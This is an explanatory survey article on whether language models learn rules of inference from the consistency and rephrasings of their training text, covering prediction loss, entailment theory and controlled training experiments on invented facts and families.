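# Do Language Models Learn Logic from the Consistency of Their Training Text?

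## The argument and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to write text of its own. Nobody programs the laws of logic into it. The hypothesis of logic as a learned regularity is one explanation of why such models can still draw valid conclusions. It holds that they learn rules of inference much as they learn spelling, because the rules help to predict text. The hypothesis relies on the consistency of what people write. If one writer says that Ana is Ben's mother, others say that Ben is Ana's child, and few deny it. A rephrasing is the same fact stated in other words, in another sentence order or in another document. Learning how rephrasings connect can help a model that has to predict many of them.

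Researchers disagree about whether language models learn logic from the consistency of their training text or only learn which words tend to occur together. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what is measured during training.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) uses the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", after which a good model assigns most of the probability to "Neil". During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more probable after the same text.

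The loss is the measure of how badly the predictions went. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,000 costs about ten. The technical name is cross-entropy. Added up over a whole text, it is also the length in bits of the file into which a program could compress that text with the model's help. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls it well known that an optimal predictor of some data is an optimal compressor of it. "Cheap" prediction, in what follows, means few bits.

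Logic accounts for a very small part of a language model's prediction loss. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to the GPT-3 model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, gives estimates. A random guesser needs 8 bits per character of English, and knowing how common each letter is reduces that to about 5. Much later in training, the model learns to choose between "he" and "she", where perfect knowledge saves less than 0.02 bits per character over guessing. Calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later adds even less to the loss, which the essay estimates at under 0.0001 bits per character. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes that the loss falls in an almost law-like manner as developers add parameters, data and computing power. However, a falling loss does not show which regularities brought it down.

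A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. To make the chat assistants that most people use, developers train a base model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The argument from consistent text is primarily about base models, because prediction is their only training.

### Entailment, consistency and closure

Sentence x entails sentence y if y must be true whenever x is true. "Ana is Ben's mother" entails "Ben is Ana's child". The converse fails, since a child's parent may be the father.

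A set of statements is consistent if all of them can be true together. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, illustrate consistency and entailment with a person who says "I have two cats". Adding "I don't have a cat" would be a contradiction. Adding "I have a cat" would be consistent but pointless, because the first sentence already entails it. "One is orange" is both consistent and new, so it is the kind of thing a speaker would say next. Since speakers tend to avoid contradicting or repeating themselves, the way sentences occur together carries some information about what they mean, and a theorem from 2022 gives conditions under which entailment could be determined exactly from that information. The linguist Zellig Harris had made the general point in 1954. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller opposed it in 2020, arguing that understanding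 requires a grasp of what speakers intend, which the text does not contain.

Consistency says nothing about truth. A carefully plotted novel is consistent, and so is a well-kept lie.

The deductive closure of a set of statements is the set together with everything that follows from it. For example, "Ana is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Carl's father" together imply that Ben is Ana's child, Carl is Ben's child and Ana is Carl's grandmother. Any corpus states only a fraction of its deductive closure. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models* (2024) uses this idea in a training method. A model generates text that some starting text implies or contradicts, estimates which of the generated text is most likely to be correct, and is trained further on that part.

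The location of the premises also matters. Inference from context uses premises in the prompt, while inference from stored facts uses premises that the model saw only in training. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give a minimal example of the second kind: the model sees a < b and b < c during training, and is then asked in the prompt only about a and c. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the more natural example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Evans defines the distinction slightly differently, by whether the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the model's output, so an answer to this question counts as "out-of-context" only if the model gives it without first writing out the year.

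### The premises

*The Scaling Hypothesis* contains an early and forceful version of the argument. People's writing implicitly relies on logic, causality and much else, so a model that has already learned the easy statistical patterns can improve further only by learning these. In a simpler version, a model has to learn arithmetic to predict that "9" comes after "5 + 4 =". *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) reports that version but expresses doubt about the further conclusion some people drew from it, that prediction alone would lead to superintelligence. The clearest recent statement is in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026). A large corpus may describe the same concept hundreds of times in slightly different ways, and fitting the structure these descriptions share takes fewer parameters than fitting each one separately. The post presents this as speculation based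 on experience with training models.

Laid out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Text reports a mostly consistent world. (Empirical.)
2. The same facts recur in many phrasings. (Empirical.)
3. A rule linking the phrasings predicts them more cheaply than separate memories do. (Arithmetic, given enough facts in enough phrasings. Whether a real corpus has enough is empirical.)
4. Training favours cheaper predictors. (Empirical.)
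5. So the model learns the rule. (The conclusion.)

At least one measurement bears on the first premise. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and searched the rest of it for statements that contradicted them. They confirmed a contradiction for 23 facts, or 3.3%, and treat this as a lower bound because the search can miss some. In one case they found, an article dates a French nobleman's dukedom to 1515, while a table in another article dates it to 1492, the year he was born. An error like this makes one fact unreliable but does little harm to any rule, since both articles still use "duke" and "born" in the ordinary way.

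Wikipedia is more consistent than most of the web, but even good sources contain bad reasoning on purpose. For example, *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) points to textbooks that print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. "Mostly consistent" probably describes factual prose fairly but overstates the consistency of a whole training corpus.

One complication for the second premise is that, if speakers avoid redundancy, someone who has just written that Ana is Ben's mother will seldom add that Ben is her child. The rephrasings must therefore come mainly from different documents by different people, so a single page rarely shows the connection between them.

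### Counting the entries

Suppose a corpus mentions n mother-and-child pairs, each in both directions. A model that memorizes every statement separately needs 2n entries, while a model that has the inverse rule (if x is the mother of y, then y is the child of x) needs n entries and the rule.

The rule also takes up space. If an entry takes c bits and the rule takes r bits, separate memories take 2nc bits and the rule-based store takes nc + r, so the rule saves space only when n is larger than r/c. The artificial names in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), generated for experiments on relations such as father and son, give a sense of scale. Each person has a first, a middle and a last name, each from a list of a hundred. That makes a million possible people, so picking one out takes about 20 bits. Suppose also that the rule takes as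 much space as 10,000 entries. That number is invented, but *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes a similar guess for arithmetic, that a network could probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need.

| Pairs in the corpus | Separate memories | One direction and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40,000 bits | 220,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 400,000 bits | 400,000 bits |
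| 1,000,000 | 40,000,000 bits | 20,200,000 bits |

With a thousand pairs the rule is a waste of space, and with a million it nearly halves the bill.

The saving also depends on both directions occurring in the text. If only a share f of the pairs appears both ways, the rule saves fn entries instead of n, and the break-even point rises to r/(fc). If one pair in a hundred appears both ways, the corpus has to mention a million pairs before the rule produces a net saving. If the text names people's mothers but never their children, the rule saves nothing, however many families the corpus describes.

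The count is based on the assumption that a model can look up an entry in either direction. A printed telephone directory shows who has the number 555 0142, but it is nearly useless for finding that person because its entries are sorted by name. Neural networks may store facts in a similar way. This is one way to think about the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to supply A when asked about B.

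Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give a version of the same break-even point for real networks. They compare two mechanisms inside a network, one that memorises its training examples and one that computes the answer by a general method. Unlike the general mechanism, the memorising one has to change with nearly every new example, so above some critical number of examples the general one becomes more efficient. Efficiency here means producing confident answers with small parameters, which matters because the training they study includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters added to the loss. The theory concerns networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, and applying it to a model of the whole web is a considerable extrapolation.

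### Does training favour the cheaper predictor?

The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. Cross-entropy counts the bits needed to encode the text given the model, but not the bits needed to describe the model itself. A network with enough spare capacity could store both directions of every pair and reach the same loss on those sentences as a network that had learned the rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, states a principle that would close this gap, that a learner minimises the sum of the two lengths, L(M) + L(D|M), where M is the model and D is the data. But Krestnikov uses compression only to motivate experiments, and does not treat it as a mechanism that anyone has measured. *Representation in large language models* makes the stronger claim that any system that minimises cross-entropy thereby achieves the shortest description.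 That may be true of an ideal predictor, but it still has to be shown for a network with a particular size and training procedure.

A second argument for the premise does not depend on the model's limited capacity. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* points out that developers now almost always make fewer than four passes over their training text, whereas a hundred passes used to be typical for small image collections. Most sentences are therefore new to the model when it has to predict them. If it has read that Ana is Ben's mother and now meets "Ben is the child of" for the first time, it has no stored copy of that sentence to draw on, but the rule relating mothers to their children would help it predict "Ana". Training may not find the rule, however. The same post warns that data can contain subtle correlations that serve as shortcuts, and that a larger model may be more likely to exploit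 them. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also raises the possibility that the signal from logic might be so faint that learning it would take more text than exists.

The opposing view accepts the account of training but rejects the conclusion. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the training objective reproduces regularities in the data and does not enforce logical implications, so output that looks like reasoning is only statistical regularity. Chan and colleagues call the valid conclusions of base models "coincidental byproducts" of fitting plausible language. They describe a simple mechanism that researchers have found in such models, which rules out names that have already appeared more than once in a passage and supplies the one that is left. This mechanism correctly completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, but it also completes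 "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow.

Højer also defines what it would mean for a model to obey a rule. Whenever y follows from x by the rule, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, and rewording x without changing its logic should shift the predictions by no more than ε, where δ and ε are both small. Someone who believes that models learn logic could accept this definition. Their hypothesis is already that logic is a regularity in the data, so the two sides disagree mostly about how general the learned regularity is, which experiments can settle.

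### Three tests for having learned a rule

*Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?* (Porada, Sordoni and Cheung, 2022) defines systematic inference as learning general rules and applying them in new settings, rather than learning particular instances. "New" can mean several things, and each meaning gives a test. The tests below are in order of strength.

1. The rule applies to new names. The prompt says that Zorin is the mother of Pell, two names that occur nowhere in the training text, and the model has to complete "Pell is the child of". Memory of particular families is no help. A habit of copying a name from the right place in the prompt could still be enough.

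2. The rule applies whatever the content. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises, and people often accept it. Psychologists call the influence of a conclusion's plausibility on such judgments a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) carries the method over to models. A model passes if it judges the argument about roses exactly as it judges the same argument about invented words.

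3. The rule applies to the model's own stored facts. Zhu and colleagues build this test into their training text by giving only one direction of a pair, that A is the father of B, and asking afterwards who the son of A is. Porada and colleagues use "birds can fly" and "robins are birds", and look at whether training on one of these sentences makes "robins can fly" more probable. The premises are nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve them as well as apply the rule.

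The third test bears most directly on the count of 2n entries. The rule was supposed to be worth learning because it would make half of the stored facts unnecessary. If a model handles new names and odd content in a prompt but still has to see every fact in both directions during training, it has learned the rule without reducing the number of facts it has to store.

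## Theory: what sentence patterns can reveal about entailment

A model could learn how statements are connected from facts that recur in many phrasings, and also from what people choose to say next. The 2022 theorem on entailment concerns imaginary speakers who avoid contradiction and redundancy. Someone who knew the exact probability of each of their texts could work out which sentences entail which others without knowing what any word meant. Merrill and colleagues, two of whom had helped prove the theorem, later applied it to real language models. The models' probabilities carried information about entailment, but mostly with the opposite sign to the one the theorem predicts.

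### Speakers who waste nothing

The speakers in the theorem follow principles of effective conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. According to Grice, people try to say what is true and informative without saying too much. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), which tests models trained on small amounts of text, includes a dialogue in which a man names watermelon as his favourite fruit and adds that it is a fruit, which is true but tells the listener nothing new.

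Suppose a speaker has just said x. The probability of saying y next is

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp( i(y | x, w) − c(y) )

where w is what the speaker believes about the world, i is the information y gives a listener who has already heard x, and c is the cost of saying y, which is higher for long or complicated sentences. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One more unit of information makes a sentence about 2.7 times as likely, and one more unit of cost makes it less likely by the same factor. Untrue sentences count as negative information, so contradictions hardly ever occur. A corpus is a collection of texts by many such speakers with different beliefs.

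If x entails y, then y adds no information after x, and only its cost affects how often people say it. The same holds when someone says y twice in a row. The test for entailment compares these two cases:

`score(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)`

The symbol `$` marks the end of the text. The first two terms measure how readily speakers go on from x to y instead of stopping. Stopping conveys nothing, so it provides a baseline. The last two terms measure how readily speakers go on from y to a second y, which is always redundant. A score near zero means y is as redundant after x as it is after itself, as expected if x entails y. If y would tell the listener something new, speakers say it more often and the score rises above zero.

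This example uses invented numbers. Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat", meaning at least one. Suppose the idealised speakers write a billion texts, a few of which begin as follows.

| Text | Notation | Number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| "I have two cats", then the end | `x$` | 2,000 |
| "I have two cats. I have a cat." | `xy` | 20 |
| "I have two cats. I have two cats." | `xx` | 20 |
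| "I have a cat", then the end | `y$` | 6,000 |
| "I have a cat. I have a cat." | `yy` | 60 |
| "I have a cat. I have two cats." | `yx` | 600 |

In this example, six counts are enough to find the direction of the entailment. After "I have two cats", speakers add "I have a cat" once for every hundred times they stop. After "I have a cat", they repeat themselves at the same rate. With natural logarithms, the score is log(20/2,000) − log(60/6,000) = −4.6 + 4.6 = 0, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". In the other direction, speakers add "I have two cats" after "I have a cat" once for every ten times they stop, because it adds information. They repeat "I have two cats" only once for every hundred times they stop, so the score is log(600/6,000) − log(20/2,000) = −2.3 + 4.6 = 2.3, and "I have a cat" does not entail "I have two cats".

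A plain contradiction such as "I don't have a cat" scores far below zero because almost nobody says it after x. Informative sentences score above zero, and some near-contradictions fall between the two and score zero by accident. This is a gap in the theorem, acknowledged in an erratum. For example, "I bought one lottery ticket" followed by "I won the jackpot" could score zero, since the second sentence is false for nearly everyone who could have said the first but very informative when it is true. The test therefore needs the further assumption that near-contradictions are uncommon.

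### From exact probabilities to estimated ones

Nobody could obtain the necessary probabilities by counting. According to an estimate published with the theorem, determining entailments between four-word sentences this way would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about 10 million times as much text.

A language model can improve on counting only if it generalises, giving sensible probabilities to pairs of sentences that nobody has written. This need to generalise connects the theorem to the hypothesis that logic is a learned regularity. A model that predicted every such pair perfectly would, in Merrill and colleagues' words, have to "implicitly model entailment". But ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to become that accurate. The score depends on the probability of texts that say the same sentence twice,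 which are so rare that a model can be badly wrong about them with almost no effect on its loss.

The first trials avoided this problem by using an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible states of the world. A program simulated speakers who produced up to 10 million texts. On average, entailed pairs scored closer to zero than other pairs. A simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two separated the two groups better than raw counts did, so even a little generalisation helped. The simulated speakers obeyed the theorem's assumptions by design.

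### What real models' probabilities showed

Merrill and colleagues then computed the score with twelve language models, from the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) to the largest Llama 2 (70 billion). These models date from 2019 to 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results are useful mainly as evidence of what text prediction alone can produce.

The sentence pairs came from four crowdsourced collections: RTE (2,490 pairs), MNLI (about 393,000), and WaNLI and ANLI (about 100,000 each). Each pair has a label for whether one sentence, the premise, entails the other, the hypothesis. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen entailed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair without entailment, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

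The largest Llama 2 did better than guessing on all four collections, and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. But entailed pairs had the higher scores, whereas the theorem requires them to have lower scores than pairs in which the hypothesis is new information. The models' predictions imply that people are more likely to say something that already follows from what they have said.

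Part of the reversal could have been an artefact of the labels, because the pairs without entailment included contradictions, which ought to score low on any theory. The researchers removed the contradictions and repeated the analysis, and the reversal remained. They also fitted a small statistical model to the labels, letting it weight the four log-probabilities freely. It mostly learned the reversed signs too, but gave less weight to the two terms involving a repeated y. One possible reason is that these networks tend to copy earlier text, and so overestimate how often people say a sentence twice.

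Models that predicted ordinary web text better also did better on the reversed test. To see when this ability appeared, the study used copies of Pythia-12b, an open model, that its developers had saved throughout training and released. Performance on three of the collections rose sharply at the same time, after about a billion tokens, which is very early in training, and continued to improve afterwards. Merrill and colleagues suggest that general features useful for entailment may emerge at this point. That would fit the hypothesis that models learn logic, but the rise could also come from the model learning that later sentences reuse words from earlier ones. Entailed sentences often share vocabulary with their premises, and the baseline controlled only for length.

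Five smaller sets generated from templates are easier to interpret because most of their words stay the same.

| Construction | Premise | Follows | Does not follow | Direction of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectives | I saw James. | I saw James or Olivia. | I saw James and Olivia. | As in the theorem |
| Numbers | At least two of the crops failed. | At least one of the crops failed. | At least three of the crops failed. | Mostly as in the theorem |
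| Quantifiers | All of the crops failed. | Some of the crops failed. | None of the crops failed. | Reversed |
| Passives | Olivia saw Mia. | Mia was seen. | Olivia was seen. | Reversed |
| Datives | Liam baked Noah a cake. | Liam baked a cake. | Liam baked Noah. | Reversed |

The theorem does better here than the count of three reversals against two suggests. "None of the crops failed" contradicts its premise, so even the original theory predicts that it will score below "Some of the crops failed". "Liam baked Noah" is so odd that a model would assign it a low probability after almost any sentence. Only the passives are a clear failure, because "Olivia was seen" is an ordinary sentence that is consistent with the premise and adds information. The models' probabilities followed the theory of the economical speaker in the connectives and most of the numbers, where the wrong answer is also consistent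 and informative.

### How often people state what already follows

The most direct explanation for the reversal is that real people write more redundant sentences than the theorem assumes. To check this, Merrill and colleagues took runs of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and answers to questions, and looked for cases where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. They counted a case only if two separate entailment classifiers agreed and it passed a manual check. The manual check removed some subtle mistakes, such as a case where the classifiers had accepted that a club with "around 230,000" members had over 230,000.

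Entailed sentences made up 0.24% of the sample from Wikipedia, 0.27% from books, 0.50% from Yelp reviews and 1.88% from one of the two news collections. As a lower bound, more than one sentence in a thousand follows from the few sentences before it. The idealised speakers would produce far fewer, because a typical sentence of at least 30 characters carries roughly 10 units of information, which would make an informative alternative of the same length e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as a redundant one. The researchers round the resulting limit to one redundant sentence in 100,000. The measured rates are about 50 to 400 times higher than even the unrounded limit.

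About 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions. For example, one reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer and then added that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a verdict of "fairly disappointed" after several sentences about watery oysters. A Wikipedia article on the extinct animal *Glaucosaurus* rules out one classification after another and then states the one left.

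These conclusions are a problem for the theorem but useful for a model learning logic from text. Perfectly economical authors would never print a conclusion that their readers could draw themselves, so their text would contain the premises without the conclusion. Real authors do print such conclusions. If a corpus of 10 billion sentences had Wikipedia's rate of 0.24%, it would contain 24 million sentences that follow from their immediate context. Many would be repetitions, but millions would be summaries or conclusions. This partly answers the worry that rephrasings are scattered across different documents because authors avoid redundancy.

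Merrill and colleagues modelled both repetition and explanation, which have different consequences for the test. Their first modified speaker repeats things because the listener may have missed them. If this caused the reversal, repeating the premise several times before the hypothesis should restore the original sign, since the listener would surely have heard it. They repeated it five times, and the sign stayed reversed. The reversed test improved, but it also improved when they inserted blank spaces instead, so the benefit probably came from the extra tokens, which give a model more steps of computation.

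The other modified speaker explains things. In this version a sentence costs less when the preceding text has prepared the listener for it. Writing Δ(x, y) for the saving that x brings to y, the score becomes

score(x, y) = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

where E is the score of the original, economical speaker. If a premise makes its conclusion much easier to take in, Δ(x, y) can outweigh E and push entailed pairs up instead of down. This account yields a prediction, that irrelevant sentences in the premise should weaken the effect. "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo." should prepare a listener less well for "Olivia lives in France" than the first sentence alone. The scores fell in this way in all the models of about 70 billion parameters, but the smaller models gave inconsistent results, and the researchers call the evidence weak.

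The account could also explain the connectives, where the hypothesis introduces a person whom the premise has not mentioned. Its weakness is that there is not yet a way to measure how much one sentence prepares a listener for another, and so determine Δ, independently of the results. Until there is, a large saving can explain any reversal, and a small one can explain any case that follows the theorem. The researchers also acknowledge that the reversal could come from systematic errors in the models' probabilities rather than from the way people write.

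### Contradiction in newer models

More recent work has moved from entailment to contradiction and from whole sentences to words. In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) used four open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. They placed each pair in the frame "Since (premise), therefore (hypothesis)" and averaged the surprisal of the content words in the hypothesis. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so it is high for unexpected words. They evaluated this average much as Merrill's group had evaluated its own score, by how often a contradictory pair scored higher than another pair.

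The result was between 67% and 70% on 1,000 pairs from SNLI, which human annotators labelled. On 120 short pairs about people in rooms, it ranged from 56% for Gemma to 87% for Qwen. On statements from the database Wikidata, such as "The capital of Malta is Valletta", it was at least 98%.

The near-perfect accuracy is weak evidence that the models learned logic. A model that has learned Malta's capital will assign "Brasília" a low probability with or without a premise, and Qwen did well when it saw only the hypothesis. The researchers then swapped premise and hypothesis, so that the premise could falsely state that the capital is Brasília and the model had to treat "Valletta" as the contradiction. Accuracy fell, but it fell less with the "since … therefore" frame. The weaker but consistent result on SNLI is better evidence that these models' predictions respond to contradiction. It does not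 help explain the reversed sign, because both the economical and the explanatory speaker avoid contradicting themselves.

The results of either test would be harder to interpret for today's chat assistants. The theorem describes text that people write, and developers train assistants further, which changes the distribution of their output. Both tests also require the probabilities of particular words, which are available for open models.

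### Cooperative speakers and missing context

The theorem's speakers give their listeners everything through the text. Real speakers leave out what the situation makes obvious, and Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculate how much this can hide. They divide the uncertainty about the meaning M that a speaker intends, for someone who has only the utterance U, into two parts:

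H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

C is the context. H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who shares that context, and I(M; C | U) is the ambiguity that only the context can resolve. No system can resolve the latter from the utterance alone, however much text it has trained on. For example, a fifth of about 905,000 Mandarin television subtitles omit a pronoun that viewers can infer. A simple rule of using the pronoun when it is present and defaulting to "I" otherwise was right 85% of the time, and classifiers based on the internal activity of six models were not considerably better.

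This limit has little effect on the cats example, since having two cats entails having one whoever is speaking. It matters for a sentence such as "Have chewing gum?", where what follows from it depends on who is meant. The limit is less severe for a model that is given the earlier conversation, because C includes that as well. We can ask about entailments that the wording itself determines without settling the wider dispute over whether form alone can teach meaning.

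A more general theorem from the same 2022 work makes a weaker assumption about speakers, requiring only that differences in entailment change the probability of some text. A perfect model's probabilities then determine which sentences entail which, whether speakers are economical, repetitive or fond of explaining. But the proof gives no formula for extracting the entailments, and there may be no practical way to do so.

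### Recoverable information and information in use

Even a perfect score on the test would not show that the model itself uses entailment. The researcher chooses the two sentences, obtains four probabilities and subtracts them, but the model may do nothing similar when it answers a question. Its probabilities could contain information about entailment that it never uses. Cheng and Cotterell argue similarly that successfully reading meanings from a model's internal activity is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model uses them.

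*France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) examines how language models handle sentences in which someone plans to visit "France or Spain", or perhaps "Germany or France". The second "France" seems redundant unless the context supplies a difference, such as a philosophy programme in France or Spain and a mathematics programme in Germany or France. Both people and language models respond to this difference. Boguraev and colleagues trace the models' response to two interacting mechanisms. The model attaches information from the context to each occurrence of a repeated word, and components called induction heads, which look back to earlier occurrences of the current word, attend selectively to those enriched versions. Tracking repeated words in this way makes the model sensitive to redundancy without an obvious general procedure for entailment.

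A model can also identify a contradiction when asked about it but fail to reflect it in its predictions. After "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", the Llama model that Shi and colleagues tested gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal of the words they compared, although John cannot be in both rooms. After "John is not in the kitchen", "kitchen" was again one of the least surprising locations. The researchers attribute this to a bias toward words that are frequent or already in the context. Yet the model identified the contradiction when they asked it directly about the bedroom premise and the kitchen hypothesis.

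## Training experiments: many phrasings of consistent facts

Web text is so vast that it is hard to tell whether a model trained on it inferred a fact or saw it stated in other words. Researchers avoid this problem by writing the training text themselves. They invent people, companies or metals, decide how often and in how many phrasings each fact appears, and then ask the model about them. They can then vary the phrasings while keeping the facts the same.

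### Facts that a model can recite but not use

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. A program chose the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. In the simplest version of the corpus, each person has one biography and the six facts always come in the same order.

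The researchers trained a small model (124 million parameters) from scratch on the biographies. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Partway through a biography, it predicted the first token of the next fact with over 99% accuracy. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, which went through the corpus 1,350 times, also failed.

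Additional versions of the same biographies changed this.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded but in the standard order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but in random orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in random orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal activity. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could hardly ever identify the employer until just before the text named it. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding details, as if it had learned that whoever was born on that date in that city and studied that subject works for Meta. A question with only the person's name does not supply those details. In the model trained on five reworded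 and reordered biographies, the probes could identify almost all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

These results are about retrieval. Anya's biography states her birth city, so the model only has to recognise a rephrasing to answer the question about it. But inference also depends on retrieval, because a model cannot apply a rule about mothers and children to a stored fact that it cannot find from the mother's name. Training on several differently worded biographies of some people also improved the answers about people with only one biography, which suggests that the model was learning a general way of storing facts under names.

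O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether rephrasing also helps a model to use a fact. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, already trained on ordinary text, on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions asked for the fact itself, while others required an inference, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They graded each answer both leniently, accepting any correct statement of the fact, and strictly, requiring the right conclusion.

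When the training repeated a fact in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. The models could often state the fact but not apply it. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. Some of those examples spelled out consequences of the fact, so the researchers also tried 24 examples that only asked the model to recall or rephrase it. The gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4, so rephrasing accounted for most of the improvement. It let Qwen3 use the new fact with abilities it already had, including whatever it knew about liquid nitrogen.

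The benefit was smaller for real documents. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, used 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports too recent to be in the training data of the open OLMo-2 models. They kept the number of tokens about these documents constant and varied how they used them. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions that require combining facts from a document.

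| Additional training text | Correct inferences |
|---|---|
| None | 41.3% |
| The original document, repeated | 42.1% |
| The document and nine paraphrases | 41.7% |
| The document, paraphrases and explanations | 49.2% |
| Explanations only | 50.9% |

There were 322 questions, so the difference between repetition and paraphrase amounts to about one question. The explanations were blog posts, textbook chapters and forum answers written by another language model. They contained the exact answers less often than the original documents did, so copying is unlikely to have caused the gain. However, good explanations often spell out connections that research papers leave implicit, so the model may have benefited from seeing inferences written out. Lee and colleagues also found that paraphrasing helps mainly when each training step uses a small amount of text, and they suggest this as a reason earlier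 studies disagreed about its value.

### Families with a rule to learn

The biographies contain no rule of inference for the model to learn. Zhu and colleagues built such rules into their invented families, so their experiment is the closest available test of the argument from consistent text.

A program creates groups of three people. Two of them have an inverse relation (father and son, husband and wife, or uncle and niece), and one of these two has a symmetric relation with the third person (friend, brother or spouse). Each person also has a job. The program writes seven sentences about each group: two for the inverse relation, two for the symmetric one and three for the jobs. Each sentence follows one of four formats, such as "A is the father of B" or "A serves as B's father". The program then shuffles the sentences into a paragraph.

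N is the number of groups, and K is the number of paragraphs about each group. Formats and sentence order are chosen again for each paragraph. With N = 10,000 and K = 10, the corpus has 100,000 paragraphs and about nine million tokens. The main model has 12 layers, or successive stages of computation, and in most experiments it is trained on no other text.

The training text also includes 500 groups from which the program has removed one direction of each relation. The researchers then tested three abilities:

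- Memory: the model answers questions about facts stated in the 500 incomplete groups.
- Inference from stored facts: the model answers "Who is the son of A?" about one of those groups, where the text states only that A is the father of B.
- Inference from context: the prompt introduces people who are absent from the training text, for example with "A is the father of B. B is the son of", and the model has to supply A.

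Zhu and colleagues tested inference from context with unfinished sentences and, after further training on questions and answers, with direct questions. The table shows accuracy on unfinished sentences with inverse relations.

| Groups (N) | Paragraphs per group (K) | Total paragraphs | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | about 0% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 200,000 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 18% |
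| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 13.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 | 30.2% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 66.6% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 95.0% |

With 10,000 groups, raising K from 1 to 10 increased accuracy from 13.5% to 95%. For symmetric relations, it rose from 18.7% to 97%. The rephrasings used only four sentence formats and a change of order. A higher K also means more text, but the researchers generally chose the number of passes through the corpus that worked best in each setting, so too little training probably does not explain the low scores.

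Rephrasing could not make up for a shortage of different facts. Training on 2,000 groups in 100 versions each produced no success, although that corpus was twice as large as the one that produced 95% success. For the two corpora of 50,000 paragraphs, accuracy was 18% with 5,000 groups in ten versions each and 66.6% with 10,000 groups in five versions each.

This roughly fits the idea that a rule is worth learning only above some number of facts. A model can handle a hundred versions of the same group by storing its facts once and learning the four formats, so more versions put little pressure on it to find the rule. More groups put more pressure on it because they add new facts. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much storage either solution needs, so the result agrees with the storage argument only qualitatively.

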